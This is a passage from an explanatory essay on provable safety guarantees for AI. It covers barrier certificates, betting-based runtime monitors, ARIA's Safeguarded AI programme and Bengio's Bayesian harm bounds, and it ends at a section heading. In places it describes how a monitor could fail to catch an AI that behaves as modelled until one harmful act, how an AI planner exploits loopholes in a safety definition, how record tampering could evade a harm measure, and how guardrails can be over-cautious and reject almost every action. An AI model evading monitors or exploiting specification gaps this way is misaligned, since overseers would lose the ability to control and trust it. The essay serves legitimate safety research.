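$$P(\text{catastrophe within } N \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \eta + Nr.$$

To see why, suppose each trajectory stops as soon as it reaches a marked state. The expected score starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises by at most $r$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $\eta + Nr$. Every trajectory that ended in catastrophe has a score of at least 1, and no score is negative, so the probability of catastrophe can't exceed the expected score.

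In the dam example, the score is 0 when the lake is below 92 metres and 1 when it is at 92 metres or higher. The lake starts below 90 metres, so $\eta = 0$. When the lake is below 92 metres, only a bad day can raise the score, so $r$ is 1 in 100,000. Over 365 days, the bound is again 0.365 per cent.

The engineers can lower this bound if they know that the river's inflow never exceeds 3 metres a day. A bad day then leaves the lake below 93 metres in the evening and below 95 at its peak, so a catastrophe requires at least two bad days. Let the score be 0 below 92 metres, ½ from 92 to 93, and 1 above that. A bad day raises this score by only ½, which halves $r$ and lowers the bound to about 0.18 per cent.

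This is still far too high. If one bad day does not make another more likely, the probability of two in a year is about 1 in 150,000. The certificate's bound is loose because the same allowance $r$ has to cover every level on every day. A score that changes with the date can give a tighter bound, for instance by assigning the band from 92 to 93 metres the probability of another bad day in the time that remains. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) reports experiments in which time-varying certificates proved higher probabilities of safety than fixed ones for every system and every length of time tested. Fixed certificates did particularly badly over long periods.

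The tighter bound also needs a stronger assumption, which can fail because storms often come in clusters. If one bad day meant a 10 per cent chance of a second that year, the risk could be about 55 times as high as 1 in 150,000. The original figure of 0.365 per cent would still be correct.

A certificate is usually much easier to check than to find, so engineers don't have to trust whoever found it. An AI system could propose the scores for the dam, and a person could check them in a few minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can write a checker for formal proofs in a few hundred lines of code, so they can rely on a proof without understanding how an AI system found it.

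### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is a gambler's money in a casino where every game is fair or favours the house. Ville's inequality implies that a gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100, however long they play and however they bet.

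If the expected danger score of a barrier certificate never rises ($r = 0$), the score behaves like the gambler's money. The probability of ever reaching a marked state is then at most $\eta$.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "supermartingale certificate" for a broader family, in which the expected change in the score must stay below a given bound. If the score has to fall on average, the certificate can prove that something good eventually happens. In the paper's example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units at each step, forwards with a probability of three quarters and backwards otherwise. Its distance from the target falls by an average of 0.005 units per step, which proves that it reaches the target with probability 1. The same method could prove a claim such as "the fields eventually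 get water", which no finite record can refute.

If the probability of a bad day stays at 1 in 100,000 forever, there will eventually be enough bad days for the dam to overflow in the worst case the model allows. To give a useful guarantee, the engineers therefore have to limit it to a specific period, such as a year.

### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. In an interval Markov decision process, each of these probabilities is a range instead of a single number. Here the states are the cells, and the ranges allow for differences between real states within a cell and for gaps in the data.

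*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) states the condition for soundness. For every real state in a cell and every action, the true probabilities of moving to each cell must be among those the model allows. A computer then works backwards from the last day, using the allowed probabilities that are worst for safety, which may differ from day to day. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the real system meets its specification.

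At the dam, the probability of moving from "below 92" to "92 to 93" lies between 0 and 1 in 100,000. Working backwards gives the figure of about 1 in 150,000, because the calculation accounts for how many days are left. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that barrier certificates are popular because they give a bound without the exact solution, which takes a lot of computation to find by working backwards through every state.

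Intervals can also be loose. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the intervals allow a system to always avoid two cells, although the real system lands in one of them at least a fifth of the time. This happens because each interval bounds the probability of moving to a single cell. Gracia and Lahijanian propose models that describe moves to groups of cells, and prove that these give tighter bounds.

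In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) build interval models from data, without knowing the system's equations. Their bounds hold for every policy at once, with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent. This matters for AI planning because a planner that compares thousands of policies will tend to choose one that looks better in the data than it is. The guarantee still covers that choice because it applies to all the policies, not just one fixed in advance.

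### How large a system can these methods handle?

Recent experiments have used small systems. Mazouz and colleagues tested their software on more than 30 cases with one to six variables. The largest was a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Each guarantee covered only 10 steps, which would be 10 days at the dam. Nazeri and colleagues tested five systems, the largest of which was a robot with four variables.

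Memory is the main obstacle for interval models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) already reported solving a model with tens of millions of transition probabilities in 30 seconds on a graphics card, but also described memory as a common bottleneck. If engineers divide each of $n$ variables into $k$ cells, there are $k^n$ combined cells, and an ordinary interval model stores up to

$$2k^{2n}$$

numbers for each action. With 100 cells per variable, that is 20,000 numbers for one variable and 20 quadrillion for four. At eight bytes each, the second model would take up 160 petabytes.

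Nazeri and colleagues reduce this to $2nk^{n+1}$ by storing the probabilities for each variable separately. The model with four variables would then need about 640 gigabytes. In their experiments, the method used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier one and raised the proven probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. However, the method assumes that the random disturbances to different variables are independent, which would be false for four reservoirs in the same valley because one storm fills them all.

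*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an "acute need for scalable solutions". One approach it discusses trains a neural network as the certificate and replaces the exact check with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This can make larger systems manageable, but the certificate is then only probably valid.

The number of variables in a model does not by itself determine how hard a proof is. The proof for the dam covers infinitely many water levels and unlimited time because somebody noticed that the controller can always release as much water as the river brings in. An electricity grid has thousands of variables, and Dalrymple's world model would have far more, so dividing everything into cells would be infeasible. Dalrymple's plan depends on AI systems finding insights like the one about the dam for these much larger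 models.

### Bounds that are true but too loose to use

Critics object that any bound provable for a large open system will be true but useless. The problem appears even in small systems. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a simple polynomial certificate proves that the probability of safety is at least 0.6 per cent. More complex polynomials raise that bound to 10.8 per cent and then 38.9 per cent. The system is the same each time, so the first two bounds are low mainly because of the certificates used. Mazouz and colleagues found that older software often proved only that the probability of safety is at least zero.

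Human behaviour makes the problem worse. If the world model allows people to do anything they are capable of, including starting a nuclear war, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 100 per cent whatever the AI system does. If the modellers exclude such behaviour, the guarantee depends on the assumption that people won't behave that way.

Dalrymple accepts that a sound bound may be too loose to justify trusting a plan, and replies that the plan would then not be released. This answers the worry that loose bounds are dangerous, because a loose bound can only overstate the risk. But if the bound is loose for every ambitious plan, the verifier will reject the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones, and the system will never do the work that was supposed to justify building it.

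Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. So if AI can be that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a plan can succeed without a bound on everything that might go wrong. A burglar can reliably rob houses by trying doors until one opens, without being able to predict which one will. An AI system could likewise adapt its plan as events unfold, while a verifier has to cover every possible event in advance.

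A better reply is that engineers can choose plans that are easy to verify. The dam's controller wastes water by releasing 2 metres when the level is at 90 metres, even in a dry week, but its proof is very short. A cleverer controller might produce more electricity but have no proof. Nazeri and colleagues build this preference into their method, which chooses the policy with the highest proven probability of success instead of the one that seems to work best. This approach will work for large systems only if some useful plans also have short proofs.

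Shorter deployments can also make proofs easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. At the dam, the bound for one week is only 0.007 per cent, but if the engineers renew the approval every week, the weekly bounds add up to about 0.37 per cent over the year. Weekly renewal does let them start each proof from the measured level and the latest forecast, and refuse approval when a large storm is coming.

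### Checking the model at run time

All these guarantees depend on the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the model is wrong. If the monitor finds any, a trustworthy back-up system takes over.

A monitor that only checks whether the level has passed 95 metres would sound the alarm after the catastrophe has happened. Giacobbe and colleagues instead test whether the certificate's conditions still hold, which can reveal a problem while the system is still safe. This is difficult because the conditions concern averages, so a rise in the danger score on one day may just be bad luck.

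Their monitor collects evidence by placing imaginary bets against the certificate. At the dam, it could start with £1 and bet a thousandth of its money each day, at odds of 99,999 to 1, that the lake will pass 92 metres that day. If the hydrologists are right, these bets are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the monitor's money then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, so the engineers can set the alarm at that level and keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm to 5 per cent or less. If the lake passes 92 metres during the first four years, the winning bet multiplies the monitor's money about a hundredfold and sets off the alarm. If the inflow never exceeds 3 metres a day, the lake will still be below 93 metres that evening, which leaves time for the back-up.

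Detection is much slower when the change is subtler. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a building that loses more heat than its model assumes. Their best method for this case, which gives more weight to past observations from similar states, detected the problem in all 50 runs. With 8 per cent extra heat loss, it typically took 3,043 observations, which would be more than eight years at one observation a day. With 12 per cent, it took 732, or about two years. In another test, they weakened a controller by 5 per cent. The certificate's condition then failed at every step, but each of their methods detected this in fewer than half of the runs.

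Planning to monitor a system means accepting that its guarantee might be wrong. This is consistent with the proof, which showed only that the system is safe if the model is sound. The monitor tests whether the model is sound, but it has the same gaps as the definition of catastrophe. If the controller floods the town by opening the gates at 85 metres, the lake never passes 92 metres, so the betting monitor does not sound an alarm.

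The method also works best against deviations that last. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the monitor will probably detect a violation that lasts long enough, but their bound on the time needed quadruples when the violation is half as large. The monitor gets years of evidence from a worn gate or a changing climate, but none from an AI system that behaves exactly as modelled until it takes a single harmful action.

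## How far have attempts to build AI with such guarantees got?

The proofs described so far cover dams, drones and other small systems. Two lines of work have tried to extend such guarantees to powerful AI. David Dalrymple wanted people to write the world model and the definition of harm in a formal language, with help from AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a machine to learn the model and the definition from data, and to act cautiously where the data leave it uncertain. The two men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* announced Bengio's appointment to the programme, which Dalrymple ran at the time.

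### The gatekeeper

ARIA is a British public agency that funds ambitious research, and it put £59 million behind the programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan. He thought the usual tests of AI models gave too little assurance, because evaluators can try only a finite list of questions and users will ask others. He wanted a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only after a proof covers every situation the world model allows. The work would go roughly as follows:

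1. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a specification of safety.
2. Engineers turn a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, into a specialised controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. A monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a back-up controller takes over if verification fails.

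Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

$$P(\text{injured with the controller, but not if it does nothing}) \le p.$$

This is causal harm with inaction as the fixed default, so a controller that does nothing during a blackout cannot violate it.

The plan was to demonstrate all this in at least one narrow domain, such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial. Dalrymple looked for predictable domains that scientists already understood in principle and that had an existing method to outperform. These criteria make sense for a first demonstration, but they exclude much of what makes human extinction hard to define.

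He hoped a narrow success would have wider effects. In his simplified game-theoretic model, AI developers have good reason to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and meanwhile yields more than about 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He estimated that people believed it would take 30 years and yield 3 per cent. A successful programme might change those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent.

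### Insulin, vaccines and missing data

The first phase of applications had a budget of £5.4 million for around ten teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which HASH wrote, describes more than 100 interviews with over 80 specialists at more than 40 companies. The team also worked with the University of Oxford to translate supply processes into mathematical models, and generated artificial data for testing.

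One proposed system would monitor medicines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Its world model would contain the expected temperatures along each route, how fast the product degrades, the possible detours and the available replacement stock. HASH's suggested safety rules forbid the system from letting a spoiled product reach a customer or recommending an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. They also require it to make sure that patients' needs are met overall when it redirects a shipment.

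These rules can conflict. Suppose a lorry carrying insulin breaks down, and the only way to get the insulin to a hospital before the hospital runs out is a flight with a slightly higher risk of the insulin warming. The second rule forbids the flight and the third seems to require it. A planner at the company would weigh the two risks, but a verifier can't check the plan unless somebody has already decided how to resolve the conflict.

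The most consistent obstacle was a lack of usable data. Much of the knowledge behind decisions was in planners' heads, and suppliers were often unable or unwilling to share their data. HASH therefore expects companies to start with systems that combine data and warn people of problems, then add predictions and advice, and automate decisions last. It planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026, so its report contains no measurements of a controller's performance and no proven bound. Vilkinsons (2026), HASH's chief executive, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the company has been developing and testing such systems with industry.

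The programme's theoretical side has produced more results to assess. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingale certificates led by Mirco Giacobbe, who also co-wrote the work on betting monitors. But those results concern small models, and the programme aimed to go much further.

### The change of course

The machine-learning track was supposed to supply the AI systems that write models, search for proofs and train controllers. In 2025 ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million grant to run the whole track, with a deadline of 1 October. On 28 November it announced that it had stopped the selection process.

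Dalrymple told ARIA that each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody, and he quickly agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. The money went to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs. These tools had been meant mainly for controlling cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process, but would now also cover software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge.

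A second cancellation followed when, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped the next phase of cyber-physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity, while existing projects ran to completion. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. Such a demonstration made most sense if developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, a hypothesis that ARIA says rapid progress has falsified.

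Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, since ARIA's programme directors usually serve three years and Dalrymple had served almost that long. He had also changed his mind about formal specifications. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* quotes him describing his former self as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys".

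Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis, appeared in May 2026. It adds a political reason for the change: an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and infrastructure that people can verify.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good precedent for this in an earlier American military research programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

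By November 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, through its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team would attack each result. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call on the same subject.

Dalrymple had set out to answer three doubts about guaranteed safe AI, and the programme has left them in different states.

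| Doubt | Planned answer | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications | In development, with more money and a wider scope |
| AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete | A controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and has a proven bound | ARIA cancelled the track before awarding the main grant |
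| Nobody would use it | An organisation that relies on such a system in production | Early industrial projects continued, and new funding went to cybersecurity |

The change of course is only weak evidence against the original idea. ARIA stopped the machine-learning track because it expected others to do the work, and no team had tried and failed. Vilkinsons says people once thought that using the mathematical tools required special training of frontier models, but no longer do. Still, the programme has not produced the evidence it was set up to produce. A verified firewall will not fill that gap, because a rule such as "no message enters the control network without a valid signature" is a red line for only one device. The device's environment is entirely digital, so its world model can be almost exact.

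The reasons for the change also weaken the larger strategy. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that run behind it. If anyone can get dangerous AI without a gatekeeper, even a perfect definition of catastrophe would constrain only the developers who chose to use it.

### A bound without a written definition

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a binary event $H$ and leave its definition open, so their approach does not require anyone to write the catastrophe predicate. The system considers many theories of the world, each of which predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. As data arrive, the system uses Bayes' rule to update each theory's probability, and the updated probability is called the posterior.

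Suppose the operators of a dam want to close the gates for a day, and three theories fit what they know.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The water gauge reads slightly low | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| The wall has a hidden crack | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 0.2 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the average is below it and the action is allowed. But if the wall is cracked, the risk is 20 per cent, about 90 times the average.

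Bengio and colleagues want a bound that holds under the true theory, although nobody knows which theory is true. A bound based on the most pessimistic theory of all would hold, but it would have to allow for any invented theory, even one in which opening a window floods the town. They therefore use only theories that remain plausible.

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. The system picks the theory with the largest product in the table, here the cracked wall, and uses the probability of harm under that theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this probability is at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

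An agent's own actions change what it observes, so this simple case is unrealistic. For the general case, they rank the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $M_\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories, $\tau^*$ the true theory, $x$ the proposed action with its context, and $D$ the data so far, then

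$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in M_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau, D).$$

This holds at every moment and for every action, with an overall probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$. Here $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability that the system gave the true theory, before it saw any data. In the dam example, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.005 brings in the theory that the wall is cracked, which raises the bound from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent.

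The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a gambler in a fair casino ever multiplies their money by a given factor. If the data come from the true theory $\tau^*$, one divided by its posterior behaves like the gambler's money, because it does not rise on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of $\tau^*$ stays above $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, and therefore above $\alpha$. Because the posteriors add up to 1, this keeps $\tau^*$ in $M_\alpha$, so the maximum over $M_\alpha$ is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

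The assumptions are demanding. The true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the system has to calculate the posteriors exactly. The operators also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $P(\tau^*)$. If a theory's prior halves with each bit needed to write it down, a true theory only 1,000 bits long would have a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still. With so small an $\alpha$, a great many strange theories could count as plausible.

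### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. An agent that seeks high rewards therefore risks causing an explosion.

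There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent starts by considering all of them equally likely. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails. One was given the true list, which the agent does not know, and another used the average risk over all the theories.

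With a strict enough threshold, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions. At a threshold of 10 per cent, it allowed many, because small risks accumulate. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would blow up in about 93 per cent of episodes. The guardrail based on the general bound rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

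The settings that let the agent work have no useful guarantee. Each list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 1 in 20,000. With an $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail counts all 1,024 lists as plausible at the start of an episode and rejects an arm if it would be too dangerous under any of them. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends, and the agent never collects the evidence that might have shown some of them to be safe enough. For an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing. On average, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but with a large $\alpha$ it usually underestimated the risk of actions that would cause an explosion half the time.

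Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence without risky experiments. They also need a way to estimate the posteriors with neural networks, which make mistakes, and a way to stop the agent from learning to exploit those mistakes.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio proposed a larger design along these lines, called Scientist AI, and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. A Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Before a separate AI agent acted, people could use the Scientist AI to estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

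The definition of harm could then be in ordinary language. If people disagreed about whether "harm" includes the collapse of a currency, different theories could contain different interpretations, and a cautious system would give weight to the more worrying ones. This might catch disasters that no drafter had listed. For example, a system that has learned what people mean by "harm" would probably classify burning a region's grain as harmful.

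A drawback of a learned concept of harm is that nobody can read its definition before the system runs. A council can debate "the water stays below 95 metres", but a learned concept is spread over many theories, and people can examine it only through its answers. Training examples also leave some interpretations open. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which $H$ means that harm occurred and another in which it means that somebody recorded harm. As long as the records are right, no observation can distinguish the two. The guardrail can keep both theories in its plausible set, and it can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

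### Does verification only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to search for bugs by running programs on random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates in AI safety promise too much.

He objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers often simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and he thinks their conclusions then no longer apply to the real program. This is a strong argument against trying to prove things about a whole network, but a weaker one against designs that check each action as it comes or put a simple back-up behind the network, because neither needs a proof about the parameters.

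His second objection concerns the world model. A proof that a system is safe in the model does not convince him unless someone also shows that the model matches reality, so he thinks the approach only shifts the difficulty to that step. His example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which he says would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people list the threats and examine each one directly.

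He is right that the difficulty moves, and Dalrymple half concedes this with criteria for applications that select domains science already understands. But moving it can still help, because engineers can examine one model of a reservoir for years, compare it with new measurements, and then use it to check a thousand controllers. A list of threats has to be just as complete, and engineers can't calculate anything with it. His advice seems better for the biology of an unknown virus, where nobody has a trustworthy model.

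The third proposal he discusses is using AI to write verified software. He broadly supports this, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks that suit it best. And an AI that only gives advice becomes an agent once someone writes the few lines of code needed to ask it for the best next action and send its answers to a robot.

ARIA's programme has since moved towards the kind of work Hatfield-Dodds approves of, but his reservation still applies. Verified firewalls make it harder for a dangerous AI to attack, but they don't limit what the AI tries to do. Ammann also acknowledges that the benefit depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI assistants are, and lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

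### Finding the proof and writing the statement

In 2026, AI systems found computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. This supports Dalrymple's bet that no special programme would be needed to develop AI that can search for proofs. But finding a proof is only part of the difficulty. Famous conjectures already have short statements that experts have agreed on for years, whereas for a power grid somebody must first write the statement, which includes a model of the grid.

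Proof search still matters for physical systems. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to find an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes that AI can learn certificates instead. For software, the main difficulty is shifting to the specification. Ammann writes that as proof search improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine. Her reading list includes a 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri whose title calls the formalisation of intent "a grand challenge".

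An error in HASH's report shows why. The report lists two key requirements for a system that plans factories up to ten years ahead. One is that supply must not fall far short of demand. The other reads: "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." The sentence is obviously missing a "no", which any human reader will supply. A verifier that checked plans against the requirement as written would accept only plans that waste money, even though its proofs would be valid.

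AI systems could help catch such mistakes. Ammann wants tools that ask people what they want, translate their answers into formal statements, and show them surprising cases that a draft specification allows or forbids. A planner who saw a "safe" plan with three useless factories would find the error in seconds. A mistake that produces only plausible plans is much harder to find, particularly if the same AI wrote the specification and chose the examples.

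*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) deals with an untrusted AI system that proposes changes to an existing specification. The AI may suggest a new number, such as a limit of 96 metres instead of 95, or a rule with a different structure. A separate program uses explicit logical rules to check whether the change is admissible. Before the change takes effect, the program also requires evidence that accounts for how the AI selected it, because an AI can try many changes and submit the one that looks best. If 100 bad changes each independently have a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 per cent. A fresh test of the selected change brings the chance of a lucky pass back to 5 per cent.

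Even then, the evidence comes from the past, and two laws can agree on everything observed so far but differ afterwards. The framework therefore has to assume that a certificate will still apply after the change. At the dam, "the river never brings more than 2 metres a day" and the same statement with "until the glacier upstream melts" added may fit every measurement equally well. An AI can write both statements and prove what follows from each, but somebody still has to decide which one to rely on.

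## Do the terms of the definition still refer to the right things in the world?

The proof for the dam is about a variable called "level". It can assure the town's safety only if that variable matches the actual water level in the lake, which the proof cannot establish. In a 1993 aircraft accident, the software worked as specified, but one of its terms had stopped matching the world.

On 14 September of that year, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides wheel brakes, it had spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway) and thrust reversers. Using either in flight can be dangerous, so the software allowed them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw,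 1994), the spoilers would extend only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs turned faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed weight on both legs. The crew could not override either rule.

Other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than normal and banked to the right against a crosswind. There was also a strong tailwind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the wings still produced so much lift at that speed that the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot was already trying to brake, without effect, and asked his colleague to help. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. (The report gives two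 conflicting accounts of the wheel speed that the brakes required.) The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. By the report's estimate, the aircraft needed about 310 more metres to stop. It had travelled 755 metres during the nine seconds before the left leg registered contact.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, because the crew could still have aborted the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the braking systems.

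The software required strong evidence that the aircraft was "on the ground" before it allowed anything that would be dangerous in the air. On the runway, this requirement delayed the braking. A term can therefore be conservative about one danger but not about another, so anyone who drafts a catastrophe predicate has to check each term against every danger it is supposed to cover.

### The world and the machine

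The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment it is supposed to affect. The two share only a few events and states, such as a signal from a sensor or the position of a switch. Customers mostly care about things further away, which the program can influence only indirectly. Jackson therefore distinguishes three descriptions:

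- the requirement $R$, which states what people want to be true of the environment;
- the specification $S$, which states what the machine must do with the signals and switches it shares with the environment;
- the environment assertion $E$, which states what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.

The engineers have to show that

$$E,\, S \;\vdash\; R,$$

which means that $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ together. At Warsaw, $R$ was that the spoilers and reversers work on the runway and never in flight. $S$ was the rule about weight and wheel speed. $E$ was the assumption that an aircraft satisfies this rule whenever it is on the runway and at no other time. The machine satisfied $S$ throughout the landing, but $E$ was false for nine seconds. A perfect proof that the software met $S$ would not have revealed the problem.

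The fact that makes $E$ false can also lie outside the part of the world that the engineers study. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, because this normally means that the driver wants to set off. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, which an engineer who considered only brakes and drivers would miss.

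Jackson's remedy is to base every description on a small set of ground terms, each with a written rule for recognising what it refers to. For example, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "uncle", "niece" and "second cousin". "Flight" is a poor ground term for an airline's software because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. The software should use take-offs and landings as ground terms and define anything else from them.

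He calls the result a narrow bridge between the description and the world. No conclusion can be more accurate than the recognition rules it depends on, so the engineers should use few rules and pick the most reliable ones. A missing rule contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a control panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve.

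A recognition rule only has to work in the world as it will be while the system operates. "The genetic mother of $y$" is clear enough today, but Jackson notes that genetic engineering might one day give a child more than one genetic mother. That is a remote worry for most software, but a more serious one for a definition that has to constrain a powerful AI system, which could itself create unfamiliar cases.

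### Proofs that held while the systems failed

Computer scientists have found the same weakness in software with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One proof held only if the network never delivered the same message twice, but the real network could.

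They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that verification works and that the remaining errors occur mostly where a formal description connects to something outside it.

An attacker can search for such places deliberately. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nevertheless showed how to read some of the traffic, with an attack known as KRACK:

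1. The attacker blocks the phone's last message, so the access point sends its previous message again.
2. The phone responds by installing the same key a second time, which resets a counter that must never repeat under one key.
3. The phone then encrypts new data with the same key and counter values as before, and an attacker who can guess one message can use it to decipher another.

The key stays secret, as proved. But users wanted nobody to read their messages, and a secret key guarantees this only if each device uses it properly. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it could not rule out a second installation. An AI planner looks for the best plan a definition permits, so it is more like this attacker than like the rain at Warsaw.

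### When the model changes

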